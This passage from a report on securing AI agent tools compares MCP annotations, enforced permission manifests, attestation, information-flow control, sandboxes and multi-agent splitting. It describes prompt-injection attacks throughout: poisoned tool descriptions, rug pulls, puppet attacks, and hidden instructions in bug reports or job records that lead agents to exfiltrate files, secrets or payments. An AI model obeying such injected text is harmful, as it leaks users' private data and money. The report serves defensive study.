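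Running the tools gave stronger evidence. The researchers placed test files outside the area each tool was supposed to reach and confirmed 150 cases of excess access. In 136 of them, the tool's reply contained the secret text from the test file. Because the researchers tested only likely candidates, the 150 cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Two of the documented flaws were in Anthropic's server for Git, a system that tracks changes to code. One tool could create a code repository in any folder where the user could write files. Another could add files from outside the repository it was working on. Anthropic has fixed both.

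None of the five causes of misstatement fits these tools well. Their descriptions stated what the developers intended, but the code had no working check to enforce it. DCIChecker could pass such a tool, since a tool described as adding files to a repository does add them. Huang, Tang and colleagues suggest that MCP let each tool declare which files it may read and write. Someone would still have to decide which files each tool should be allowed to access. The researchers used a language model to help decide this but did not measure its accuracy.

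### The dispute over untrusted hints

The Model Context Protocol's designers expected some declarations to be false. The protocol's blog post on annotations says that co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers, reviewing the original proposal, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but asked what a client could do with a flag it knew it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title.

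As a compromise, the designers called every annotation a hint, told clients to distrust hints by default, and let each client decide how much weight to give them. The post gives two main reasons for this. Some servers deserve trust, such as those a company runs for its own staff, and a client can use their hints to decide which calls need approval. For other servers, a runtime can check the hints against other evidence.

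The first argument depends on runtimes distinguishing trusted servers from untrusted ones, but according to the post, most treat installation as a sign of trust. If a user installs an unknown server to try it out, these runtimes give its hints the same weight as those of a company's internal server.

An honest developer's hints can also be inaccurate, because of outdated text or coding errors. The flaws in Anthropic's Git server show that even a reputable developer's tool can access more than intended. A company that relies on hints from its own servers still has to check them when the code changes.

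For a server that lies, the uses of hints differ in how much harm they allow.

| How a runtime uses a hint | What a false hint can do |
|---|---|
| Skips approval for a "read-only" tool | A destructive call runs without a prompt |
| Retries a tool marked as safe to repeat | A payment may go through twice |
| Skips checks on output from a "closed-domain" tool | Hidden instructions from outside reach the model unchecked |
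| Adds a warning for a "destructive" tool | The extra warning doesn't appear, but any ordinary prompt still does |
| Displays the tool's title | A misleading title may influence the user's approval |
| Combines the hint with other evidence | The effect depends on whether the server also controls that evidence |

A runtime can therefore safely let hints add precautions but not remove them. If it starts with the precautions it would apply to an unannotated tool, and hints can only add to them, a dishonest server can't use false hints to avoid any of them. The drawback is that hints can then never let the user skip a prompt. Deciding when to prompt is the most common use of hints today, and Spahr-Summers's objection applies most strongly to that use.

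The post distinguishes hints from contracts and reaches a similar conclusion, that a feature useful only when a declaration is true belongs in the authorization system or the runtime, not in an annotation.

Using hints as one input among several works only if the other inputs are independent of the server. The post suggests a rule that blocks open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. A server's developer could evade the rule by marking a mail tool as closed-domain. Checking that label against the tool's description wouldn't help, because the same developer wrote both. But a runtime that monitored the tool's network connections could detect the false label.

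## Does enforcement make a false declaration harmless?

A runtime enforces a declaration if it blocks any access the declaration leaves out. This protects users from under-declarations but not from over-declarations.

| | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Under-declaration | The tool uses undeclared access, usually unnoticed | The call fails |
| Over-declaration | The tool works | The tool works and holds access it doesn't need |

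Let D be the access a tool declares, N the access its job needs, and C all the access its code could use. Under enforcement, the tool can use at most

C ∩ D.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) calls this guarantee capability confinement. If D lacks part of N, some legitimate calls fail, which is safe but disruptive, and users complain until the developer adds the missing permission. Nobody complains when D contains more than N, because no calls fail. Enforcement therefore replaces hidden access with inflated requests, which is an improvement because a reviewer can at least see that a calendar reader has requested network access.

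Pandey and colleagues argue that this would explain why Android apps usually over-declare while agent skills more often under-declare. They also point to earlier studies of browser extensions and of 199,295 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, which found that developers requested more permissions than they needed. These kinds of software differ in many other ways, so the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

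Removing excess permissions takes work, as it does with a shared policy. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) notes that developers often request several network permissions together when they need only one, and that pressure to release new features leaves them little time to check each permission.

### AgentBound

Fine-grained permission control is still uncommon in agents, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Bühler and colleagues' AgentBound adds it to local MCP servers without changing their code. Its manifest contains a short description of the server and a list of capabilities from a fixed vocabulary, which covers files, the operating system, the network, devices such as cameras, and a few other resources such as the clipboard.

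These capabilities are general, so the user has to make them specific. In the documentation example from the start of the report, this works as follows.

1. The FileSystem server's manifest declares reading and writing files. The Fetch server's manifest declares outgoing network access.
2. On the first run, the runtime asks the user which files and addresses each server may use. The user lets FileSystem read the source folder and write the README file, and lets Fetch contact one documentation site.
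3. AgentBound starts each server in its own container, a type of sandbox, with access to only those files and addresses.
4. If the agent later requests a kind of access that a server's manifest doesn't list, AgentBound stops the run.

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, telling the model to send every file it reads to malicious.org and then erase the file. The model may follow the instructions, but FileSystem can't overwrite the source code, and Fetch can't contact malicious.org. The attack could still erase the README, which the user made writable.

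Separate containers also prevent the bundling described earlier, in which the Fetch server could read the source code because FileSystem needed it. User consent provides some protection against over-declaration. If Fetch's manifest also requested file access, the user could refuse to name a folder. This protection depends on users reading the requests, which AgentBound repeats on each run for permissions that change, such as access to a different project folder.

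The network restriction has gaps. AgentBound installs the server's package before turning on the restriction, so code that runs during installation can still use the network. The firewall also filters by IP address, so it can't distinguish between two websites that share one.

AgentBound adds little delay. In 1,000 runs of four common operations, such as reading a file, it added an average of 0.6 milliseconds on a Mac and 0.29 on a Linux machine. Starting a server took roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds longer, but a server normally starts once per session.

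### How accurate the manifests were

Bühler and colleagues used language models to write manifests for 296 of the most popular MCP servers. GPT-5 mini drafted five manifests from each server's code and documentation, and GPT-5 merged them into one. The researchers then asked the developers of 96 of the servers to review the results.

Of the 96 developers who were sent requests, 71 didn't reply, 17 accepted the manifest unchanged, 4 rejected it, and 4 were still discussing it. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is the 17 acceptances divided by the 21 decisions. Acceptances make up 68% of the 25 replies and 18% of all 96 requests.

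None of the developers who replied reported a missing capability, but some objected to excess access. One said the server only called online services and didn't need to read local files. Another wanted the server to have only the environment variables it used, whereas the manifest had requested environment variables in general. These settings often contain access keys.

The researchers also compared the generated manifests for 48 servers with manifests they wrote by hand. Each manifest required a yes-or-no decision on 17 capabilities, and the two versions agreed on 787 of the 816 decisions (96.4%). But only 28 of the 48 manifests (58%) matched exactly.

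These figures are consistent because a manifest matches exactly only if all 17 decisions do. If each decision had a 96.4% chance of matching, independently of the others, the share of exact matches would be

0.964¹⁷ ≈ 54%.

The 96.4% also includes many easy decisions, since few servers need a camera or a microphone.

Exact matches matter more for enforcement, because one missing capability can break a server. In the 29 disagreements, the model left out a capability 23 times and added one six times. The additions alone could explain at most six of the 20 imperfect manifests, so at least 14 had an omission. If the handwritten versions were correct, AgentBound would have blocked something that at least 14 of the 48 servers needed. Users would probably notice those failures, but not the six additions.

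The handwritten versions may contain mistakes too, since only one researcher wrote each. The developers' reviews and this comparison also gave different results, perhaps because an unnecessary item on a short list is easier to spot than a missing one.

### Which attacks AgentBound stopped

The researchers first wrote a server designed to steal the private key a user needs to log in to other computers. Without AgentBound, it succeeded. When AgentBound blocked only network access, the server could read the key but not send it. When AgentBound also restricted file access, the server couldn't read the key.

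They then tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections.

| Attack | How it works | Stopped | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-level attack | The server's own code is malicious or has a flaw | 4 | 2 |
| Tool poisoning | A tool's description contains hidden instructions | 2 | 0 |
| Rug pull | A server behaves well at first, then changes its tool description | 1 | 0 |
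| MCP prompt injection | An attacker puts instructions into the agent's input | 1 | 2 |
| Puppet attack | One server's description makes the model misuse another server's tool | 0 | 1 |
| Combination of several | | Partly | Partly |

The attacks that AgentBound stopped needed a file, command or address outside the server's permissions. In one, a maps server secretly switched from Google's address to an attacker's. The code stored the attacker's address as character codes, which made it hard to spot, but the container blocked the connection.

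The attacks it missed stayed within those permissions or affected only the model. In the puppet attack, the description of a time server included an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments. The payment tool then contacted its usual service, but with the wrong recipient. Another server, which needed database access to work, let attackers insert commands into its queries.

Fourteen servers are too few to estimate how many real attacks AgentBound would stop. The test also assumed honest manifests. For the four servers from the first collection, the researchers used manifests generated from the original, harmless versions, and wrote the other ten themselves. A malicious developer would write a manifest that included the access the attack needed.

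### Enforced manifests for agent skills

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agent skills. The system checks each tool call against the skill's manifest. If the call runs a command, a language model also reads the command and any scripts it uses, and lists the permissions they need.

For example, a skill for editing Word documents has permission to read and write files but not to send data to websites. In the test, an attacker adds a step that runs a supposed backup script, which uploads the document to the attacker's server. SkillGuard detects that the script needs an undeclared permission and blocks it.

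The researchers tested 50 skills with three coding agents. They hid a malicious instruction inside a plausible step in one version of each skill and inserted it openly in another. The table gives success rates without and with SkillGuard.

| Agent | Hidden attacks | Open attacks | Legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex CLI | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
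| Claude Code | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

The agents used small models, and larger current models may resist more of these attacks on their own. Codex CLI had the largest relative drop in successful attacks, but it was also the only agent to complete fewer legitimate tasks, 32 of 41 instead of 40.

Among attacks that worked without SkillGuard, more than half still worked with it when the malicious instruction was hidden, and about half when it was open. The test automatically approved every permission a skill had declared, so an attack could succeed by using one of those. False declarations don't explain the result, because two researchers wrote each manifest by hand from the safe version of the skill. Pan and colleagues conclude that some high-risk permissions need to be narrower, for example by listing the allowed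 targets. Attackers couldn't change the manifests in either the SkillGuard or the AgentBound experiment, so neither measured how well enforcement works against deliberate over-declaration.

### What a local sandbox can't control

Even a true manifest can grant enough access for an attack. In the manifests that Bühler and colleagues generated, 83.1% of servers needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files. At least 57% therefore needed both, which is enough for a malicious server to steal files by itself. The user's choice of folders and addresses limits which files the server can take and where it can send them, but it can still misuse the access it needs, as the unofficial Postmark server did when it copied outgoing mail to attackers.

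Tools on the same server also share its manifest. In the documentation example, the FileSystem server's reading tool needs only the source folder, but its code runs in the same container as the writing tool, so it can also change the README. AgentBound separates servers from one another but not the tools within a server, so each tool still has the combined permissions of all the tools on its server.

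Huang, Tang and colleagues propose file declarations for each tool, which would address this if the runtime enforced them. The runtime would still need a way to apply different limits to tools that share a process, such as starting a separate copy of the server for each tool.

Their experiments suggest that such limits can work. They tested each of the 150 file-access flaws they confirmed against a sandbox policy based on the tool's apparent purpose. In each case, the attack worked without the sandbox and failed inside it, while an ordinary call still worked inside it. The ordinary call was there to check that the policy didn't stop the tool from working altogether, but one successful call doesn't show that the policy allows everything the tool legitimately does.

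A local sandbox also can't control what happens at an online service. It can let a server contact an email provider, but that connection is normally encrypted, so a firewall can't tell a request to read a message from a request to delete one. The service decides what to allow based on the token. In the PocketOS accident, a container that permitted connections to Railway would have let the deletion request through. If the MCP server runs on another company's computers, its code is outside the user's sandbox. Huang, Tang and colleagues left hosted servers out of their tests because they couldn't reproduce the environments those servers ran in.

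Finally, when a model writes a manifest from a server's code, the code can mislead it. A malicious developer could add comments or documentation that give a plausible reason for unnecessary access. AgentBound requires the model to choose capabilities from a fixed vocabulary and give a reason for each, but neither rule ensures that the reason is true. The model also skips the files of third-party packages, so the manifest may omit access that only those packages use. Such an omission is fairly safe under enforcement because the package's calls fail. Including an unnecessary capability is a more serious mistake. Bühler and colleagues tested the manifest generator on popular servers, not on code designed to mislead it.

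### Checking whether a declaration is true

Enforcement doesn't expose over-declarations, so somebody also has to check the manifest. The available methods differ in what they detect and who would have to use them.

| Check | Who would operate it | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzing code | The developer, a marketplace or a company's security team | Undeclared access, and declared access with no matching code | Disguised code, unsupported languages and remote servers |
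| Observing a test run | A marketplace or security team with a suitable sandbox | Undeclared access that the tool uses | Access the tool doesn't use during the test |
| Removing permissions one at a time | Someone with realistic tasks and a way to test the results | Permissions a task doesn't need | The needs of other tasks |
| Admitting only attested servers | A trusted signer, the server's operator and the runtime's operator | Servers that no trusted signer has approved | False statements by the signer and later changes in behavior |

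Code analysis is the easiest to automate. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard suggest that developers run mcp-sec-audit, their capability checker, on every proposed code change and reject changes that add critical risks. Its code search needs only the source files. The version that observes a running server needs a Linux machine with special monitoring and containers with elevated privileges, so it suits a security team better than an ordinary user.

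Analyzing an agent skill's files and running the skill can give very different results. Pandey and colleagues found evidence in the files that half of 6,309 skills could run commands. When they ran almost all of them once in a sandbox, they saw only about one in twelve do so. File analysis includes features that a user may never need, while a single run leaves most of those features untested. Some skills contained a setup script that changed the agent's permanent settings, but the test never ran it because no other file mentioned it.

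If a test run shows a tool using access missing from its manifest, the tool under-declares. A permission that goes unused in the run doesn't prove over-declaration, because another task may need it.

Runtime monitoring can also attribute the agent's own actions to a tool. Pandey and colleagues made comparison runs for a smaller group of skills, and the agent ran commands and read environment variables in every run, so those actions were not evidence about the skills. The results of mcp-sec-audit may have a similar problem. Five of the seven JavaScript servers in its test got the same risk score from the sandbox, although they had different flaws. The score may partly reflect what any such server does when it starts, and the test included no harmless servers for comparison.

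Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, tested for unnecessary permissions more directly. They studied rule files, which give coding agents instructions about a project and which an attacker can alter. A language model lists the permissions that a file's instructions request. Aletheia then has the agent do a task with all of them, and again with each one removed in turn. Permission p is unnecessary for the task if

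the result passes with D, the result passes with D \ {p}, and the second sandbox allows less access.

The last condition is there because permissions can overlap. Removing permission to read one file changes nothing if the agent can still read the whole folder.

In one example, the task is to rename a function, but the rule file also tells the agent to upload an archive to another computer. The upload requires permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and contact that computer. If the agent can rename the function correctly without contacting that computer, Aletheia flags the file.

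Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rule files in the test and three of 85 harmless ones. It took an average of 44 seconds and cost $0.22 per file. However, every test used the same function-renaming task, for which most unusual permissions are unnecessary. A harmless rule about publishing software needs network access to publish, but not to rename a function. Checking a tool's manifest would require tasks that cover everything the tool is meant to do. With six permissions and 20 tasks, that would take 7 × 20 = 140 runs.

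If an agent has two editing programs, it can do without either one but not both, so Aletheia may flag two permissions that an administrator can't remove together. A failed run also doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, since agents sometimes fail for other reasons.

### Admitting only attested servers

A company that can't inspect a server's code can still limit its agents to servers approved by someone it trusts. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes such a system, built for an agent called Enclawed.

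1. Someone with a trusted key signs a short document that identifies the server and states how sensitive the data it handles may be.
2. The server's operator publishes the document at a standard web address.
3. Before using the server, the runtime checks the signature and whether the signer has authority to approve that level of sensitivity. The document can also list the web hosts for which it is valid.
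4. Before each call, the runtime checks that the tool is on a list that its own operator has approved for that server.

The signature shows who approved the server, but not whether its tool descriptions are accurate. The list of tools is a separate protection, like the approved list that Errico and colleagues recommend.

In Metere's main example, the agent uses Google's remote server for Gmail. The operator allows tools for listing labels, searching messages and creating drafts. If a prompt injection leads the model to call a deletion tool, the runtime refuses before sending anything to Google. Google doesn't publish an attestation, so Enclawed relies on a locally signed file. The protection here therefore comes from the operator's choice of server and tools.

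Metere had a language model invent 27,025 tool names that might get past the list, and the runtime rejected all of them. This is weak evidence of the design's strength, because the runtime accepts only exact matches. A smaller set of designed attacks was more useful because it showed that an earlier version accepted a valid document copied to a different website. Metere fixed the flaw. Metere, who works for the company that makes Enclawed, acknowledges that the system can't stop an approved server from misusing its permitted tools.

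Attestation also requires more cooperation than the other checks. Signers have to protect their keys and decide whom to approve, server operators have to publish the documents, and each runtime's operator has to decide which signers to trust. There is some precedent for this in package registries such as npm and PyPI, which distribute JavaScript and Python code. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes how malicious uploads forced these registries to adopt stronger signing and checks on publishers.

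Attestation also doesn't solve tools changing after approval. Shen and colleagues describe servers that load part of their code from another website while running. For agent skills, *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes one signature over the manifest, instructions and scripts. Changing any of them would invalidate the signature, and the runtime would reject an older signed version once it had seen a newer one. This works because users download the skill's files. A remote server's operator can replace the code without sending the user anything to verify.

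## What stops permitted calls from combining into harm?

Suppose every tool declares its access accurately and the runtime enforces every declaration. A user asks the five-tool assistant to summarize a tax return, find an accountant's email address on the web, and send the summary to that address. The assistant makes three calls.

1. The file search reads the tax return.
2. The web fetcher downloads a page that an attacker wrote, which gives the attacker's address as the accountant's.
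3. The mail sender sends the summary to that address.

The task needs all three permissions, and each tool uses only the access it declared. The attacker still gets the private data, because the session combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out, which together are known as the "lethal trifecta".

No check limited to one call at a time can reliably prevent this. In a second session, the user might type the same address because they want to write to its owner. The third call is identical in both sessions, so a check that depends only on the call must produce the same result in both. Allowing the call leaks the first user's tax return, while blocking it stops the second user from sending a legitimate email. The sessions differ in where the address came from, which the call doesn't record.

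Searching outgoing messages for private text doesn't solve the problem either. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that models routinely paraphrase, summarize or translate what they read, so the outgoing text may not match the file. Untrusted text can also influence which tool the model calls next without any of its words appearing in the call.

A runtime can track what the session has read, or whoever sets up the agent can divide the tools so that no single agent can complete a harmful sequence of calls.

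### Tracking what a session has read

The simplest session rule, from the Model Context Protocol's blog, blocks an agent that has read private data from using tools that reach the outside world. Information-flow control is a more general version that gives each piece of data two labels, one for who may read it and one for whether an outsider could have written it.

Let Rᵢ be the set of people who may read item i. After the model has read k items, its output may go only to people in

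R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₖ.

A session is labeled untrusted if it contains even one untrusted item. Before each call, ordinary code compares the session's labels with the tool's policy and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see those figures yet. Once the agent has read both, its output may go only to people allowed to read both emails, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the runtime won't send Marco a reply without approval.

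In the tax example, the user is the only permitted reader of the return, so the runtime would stop the email and ask the user. It would do so even if the web page had given the accountant's real address, because it can't tell which address is right.

Microsoft added an experimental version of these rules to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub.

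1. The agent reads a public bug report with a hidden instruction to post the project's secret settings as a comment. The runtime marks the session as untrusted.
2. The model follows the instruction and reads the settings file. The runtime allows this but marks the session as private.
3. The model tries to post the comment. The commenting tool accepts only public data, so the runtime blocks the call or asks the user.

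The attack misled the model, but the secrets didn't leak. But the protection depends on developers labeling their data sources. The runtime treats data from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public, so a forgotten label can remove the protection without anyone noticing. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should adopt a stricter default, like the one MCP uses for missing annotations.

Microsoft also suggests using MCP annotations to set policies for servers without labels, for example by always allowing tools marked read-only and closed-domain. This would save work, but a server's false annotation could then weaken the session rule.

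### Hiding untrusted text from the model

A session label can quickly make an agent useless, because one untrusted email may block every important action for the rest of the session. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, the research system behind Microsoft's feature. FIDES reduces this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tools. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar.

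1. The runtime stores the emails in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and can answer only yes or no to whether they contain a meeting request.
3. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the meeting details into another variable.
4. The main model calls the calendar tool with that variable, without having read the emails.

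A hidden instruction can still make the second model give a wrong answer or the wrong details. But the only text from the emails that reaches the main model is a yes or no, which can't carry an instruction to call a different tool. The policy has to make an exception for that answer because it comes from untrusted text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for Progent, but without the yes-or-no restriction. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either agent.

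Those zeros exclude three successes that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted against FIDES with checks, which the researchers rejected after reviewing them. Across the systems they tested, the rejected cases included Slack messages that the policy allowed and attacks that changed some text without changing the agent's actions. The researchers also labeled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks used. A company would have to work out which fields an attacker could write to.

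The checks had a large cost, as the share of tasks completed without any attack shows.

| Area | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 42% | 50% |

FIDES recovered only a small part of the task completions lost to the checks. Some of its failures happened because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls, and a better model helps with those. With OpenAI's o1, the completion rate for travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

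Other failures were by design. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment or update the user's details. Reading the file made the session untrusted, so FIDES blocked the action. A more capable model can't complete these tasks without breaking the policy, because they require the agent to let a file's contents determine what happens to the user's money.

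FIDES also leaves a small leak. Someone who can see which tools an agent calls may be able to infer private information from the sequence of calls. Costa and colleagues accepted this because preventing it would stop the agent from taking almost any visible action after reading something private.

### Dividing the tools

Instead of tracking data, an administrator can limit in advance which calls can be combined. One way is to offer fewer tools for each task, as Iyer and Suresh Babu's gating does. Another is to give reading and writing tools separate credentials, so that a stolen or misused reading token doesn't allow changes. The most thorough way is to use separate agents, each with its own conversation, tools and credentials.

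The five-tool assistant could become three agents:

1. A private-data agent has the calendar reader, the file search and the test runner, in a sandbox without network access.
2. A web agent has only the web fetcher and can't read the user's files or calendar.
3. A mail agent has only the mail sender.

No agent then has both a reader and a sender, so each of the six leak paths requires data to pass between agents.

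In July 2026, Microsoft advised companies to use different roles or tools for reading and writing, restrict each agent to an approved list of tools, and require extra approval for actions such as deletion and export. It also recommended analyzing an agent's combined permissions as well as each role, and granting higher privileges only for the duration of a workflow. It warned that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent. The guidance describes permission creep starting when a team gives an agent a broad reading role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants more access than the fixes require instead of redesigning the role.

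In October, Microsoft added that agents with different responsibilities should have different identities, so a company can revoke one agent's access without affecting the rest. It also advised developers to replace general tools, such as one that runs any database query, with narrow ones, such as one that retrieves an invoice. Its example agent can read from one storage container, up to 20 times per run and up to 5 megabytes at a time. Such limits reduce the size of a leak, but an attacker may want only one invoice. Microsoft gives no data on how well these measures work, and it sells the identity services that many of them use.

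### Sandboxes around coding agents

Model Context Protocol's post on annotations reports that developers of autonomous agents often see confirmation prompts as friction and rely on sandboxing instead. A coding agent's sandbox usually keeps the same limits for the whole session, regardless of what the agent has read.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a sandbox that is off by default and covers only shell commands. By default, sandboxed commands can write to the project folder and a temporary folder. To reach a new web domain, a command needs approval from the user or, in auto mode, from an automated classifier. If a command fails in the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it outside, unless the user has disabled that option. The agent's own file tools follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access.

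A user can confine everything by running all of Claude Code inside a sandbox, container or virtual machine, which Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends for unattended work. But all the tools then share one policy again. AgentBound avoids this for MCP servers by running them in separate containers.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a stricter default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it runs with network access off, and on a user's computer the operating system typically confines it to the current workspace. In the cloud version, a setup phase can use the network to install packages before the agent starts work. This resembles Wang and Zheng's proposal to give each stage of a task different permissions.

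A sandbox without network access breaks the trifecta for everything inside it, however much private data the agent reads, just as a session rule would if it blocked outbound calls from the start. Anthropic warns that once the user allows any network access, the agent can leak data it can read. Anthropic also notes that an agent with free access to the file system could escape the sandbox and regain the network, so file restrictions are necessary too.

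Restricting the agent's destinations narrows the remaining path. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, requires approval for unfamiliar ones and takes web pages only from its cache. A cached page can still contain hidden instructions, but if the agent's requests never reach the site's owner, an attacker can't collect data from them. The letter-by-letter leak that Willison described relied on such requests reaching the attacker. For users or workloads that must not share data, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments, which is a form of splitting.

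### When separate agents exchange data

Agents that work on the same task usually have to exchange data, which can undo their separation. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) presents a way to check for this before deployment. Agent U can influence agent V if U writes to something that V reads, such as a shared folder or queue. Two agents that can message each other directly can influence each other, even if the designer meant the link to be one-way. A helper that only receives tasks still returns results, which may contain an injected instruction.

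If A(V) is the set of actions that V may take, the effective reach of U is

A(U) ∪ A(V₁) ∪ A(V₂) ∪ …,

where V₁, V₂ and so on are all the agents that U can influence directly or through others. This is the union from the shared policy again, now spread over several agents. If the private-data agent can message the mail agent, all three readers can supply the mail sender again. Connecting it to the web agent as well restores all six leak paths.

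In Parisel's invented example, one agent requests access to a restricted resource and writes supporting evidence to a queue. A second agent reads the evidence and decides whether to grant the request. Neither agent has especially broad permissions, but the first can influence the decision on its own request.

The analysis counts a link only if it connects resources that are far enough apart in the company. The distance between two resources is

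F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth in the company's hierarchy of the smallest unit that contains both, and F rises from 1 to 2 with their sensitivity. A sensitive finance resource and a sensitive engineering resource, both under an operations division at depth 1, have a distance of 1.75 × 1/8 ≈ 0.22. Each company chooses the distance at which a link starts to count. In Parisel's example, a link within one finance team scores about 0.01 and drops out, although a leak within a team can also do harm.

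The method overestimates the danger by design, because it shows where influence is possible, whether or not data actually flows. It also does not account for timing or content filters, and Parisel did not test it on real systems.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested recombination with working agents. Each agent used CaMeL, a defense similar to FIDES. In CaMeL, one model writes a program from the user's request without seeing any tool results, and a second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted data. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack.

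1. A database agent retrieved the applicants' records, which contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address.
2. A coordinating agent had the records summarized and put the summary into a written request to a notification agent.
3. The notification agent treated that request as its user's instructions. It sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

Each agent followed its own rules. The first two treated the hidden text as untrusted data, but the third received it as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it can happen in any such group of two or more agents if one tool returns untrusted data and agents can put tool results into their requests to one another.

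Researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialized agents with a coordinator and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The fix they tested sends instructions and data to the next agent separately.

| Protection | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Divided tools only | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL in each agent, with separate channels for instructions and data | 0.0% |

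Dividing the tools was not enough protection by itself. With division alone, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers didn't run the same attacks on undivided agents, so the test doesn't show how much the division helped. The 0.2% also doesn't show what a determined attacker could do, because the benchmark's attacks were not designed to exploit the boundary between agents. All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in each agent used boundary laundering.

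### What the channel between agents must guarantee

Splitting tools across agents helps only if outside text reaches the next agent as data, never as part of its instructions. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' fix, the coordinator sends a fixed instruction, such as "send the provided content to the recipient", and passes the content separately as a variable that the next agent's planning model can't read. The program that runs the agents rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, so the protection doesn't rely on a model following the rule.

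This prevents hidden text from adding a new call, but not from changing the content of a call that was already planned. In the tax example, the attacker's address could pass through the data channel as the recipient. The data therefore has to keep its labels, so that the mail agent's runtime can identify the summary as coming from a private file and the address as coming from an untrusted page. The researchers' system can carry such labels, but they didn't test it with policies that use them.

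The channel must also carry no data back, even indirectly. In the documentation example, suppose one agent downloads web pages and passes them to a second agent, which reads the source code and writes the README without network access. A hostile page could make the second agent write a bad README but not send the code anywhere. However, if the second agent can ask the first for more pages, it can put source code in the web addresses it requests. The user or a fixed program should therefore choose the pages.

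Short answers limit a leak only if the runtime also limits the number of answers. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. A choice among 26 links, as in the letter-by-letter leak, carries up to log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, and the bits add up over repeated choices.

### The price of blocking combinations

Most of the lost convenience comes from making agents plan before they see the data. On AssetOpsBench, a test of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Separating instructions from data between agents lowered it by only another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so these losses may shrink as models improve.

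Some failures were hard to notice. When an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates, it sometimes returned data for nearby dates instead. The coordinator had fixed its plan in advance and used the wrong data without checking.

Session rules require more configuration than a sandbox. To add an existing MCP server to Microsoft's labeling system, a developer has to describe each tool's output, write a function that labels its results, and assign the tool a policy. For a server with 20 tools, that is 60 items to write and keep up to date. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, has experimental support for labels, but its built-in policies cover only some of the tools on GitHub's own server.

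In return, the user may see fewer prompts. Under Microsoft's rules, an agent that works only with public repositories, or only with private ones, can finish without prompting the user. The runtime intervenes when an agent has read both untrusted and private material in one session and tries to post publicly. A prompt at that point can also show the user which data would leave and who would receive it, which is easier to judge than a request to run a command.

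Neither session rules nor separate agents can replace the user's judgment when a task needs the dangerous combination. An agent that pays bills has to read documents from outsiders and then send money to the accounts listed in them. If a session rule blocks the payment, the agent can't do its job. If one agent reads the bill and another pays it, the account number still has to pass between them. The runtime can prompt the user to approve the recipient and the amount, but the user has to check the account number against something other than the bill.
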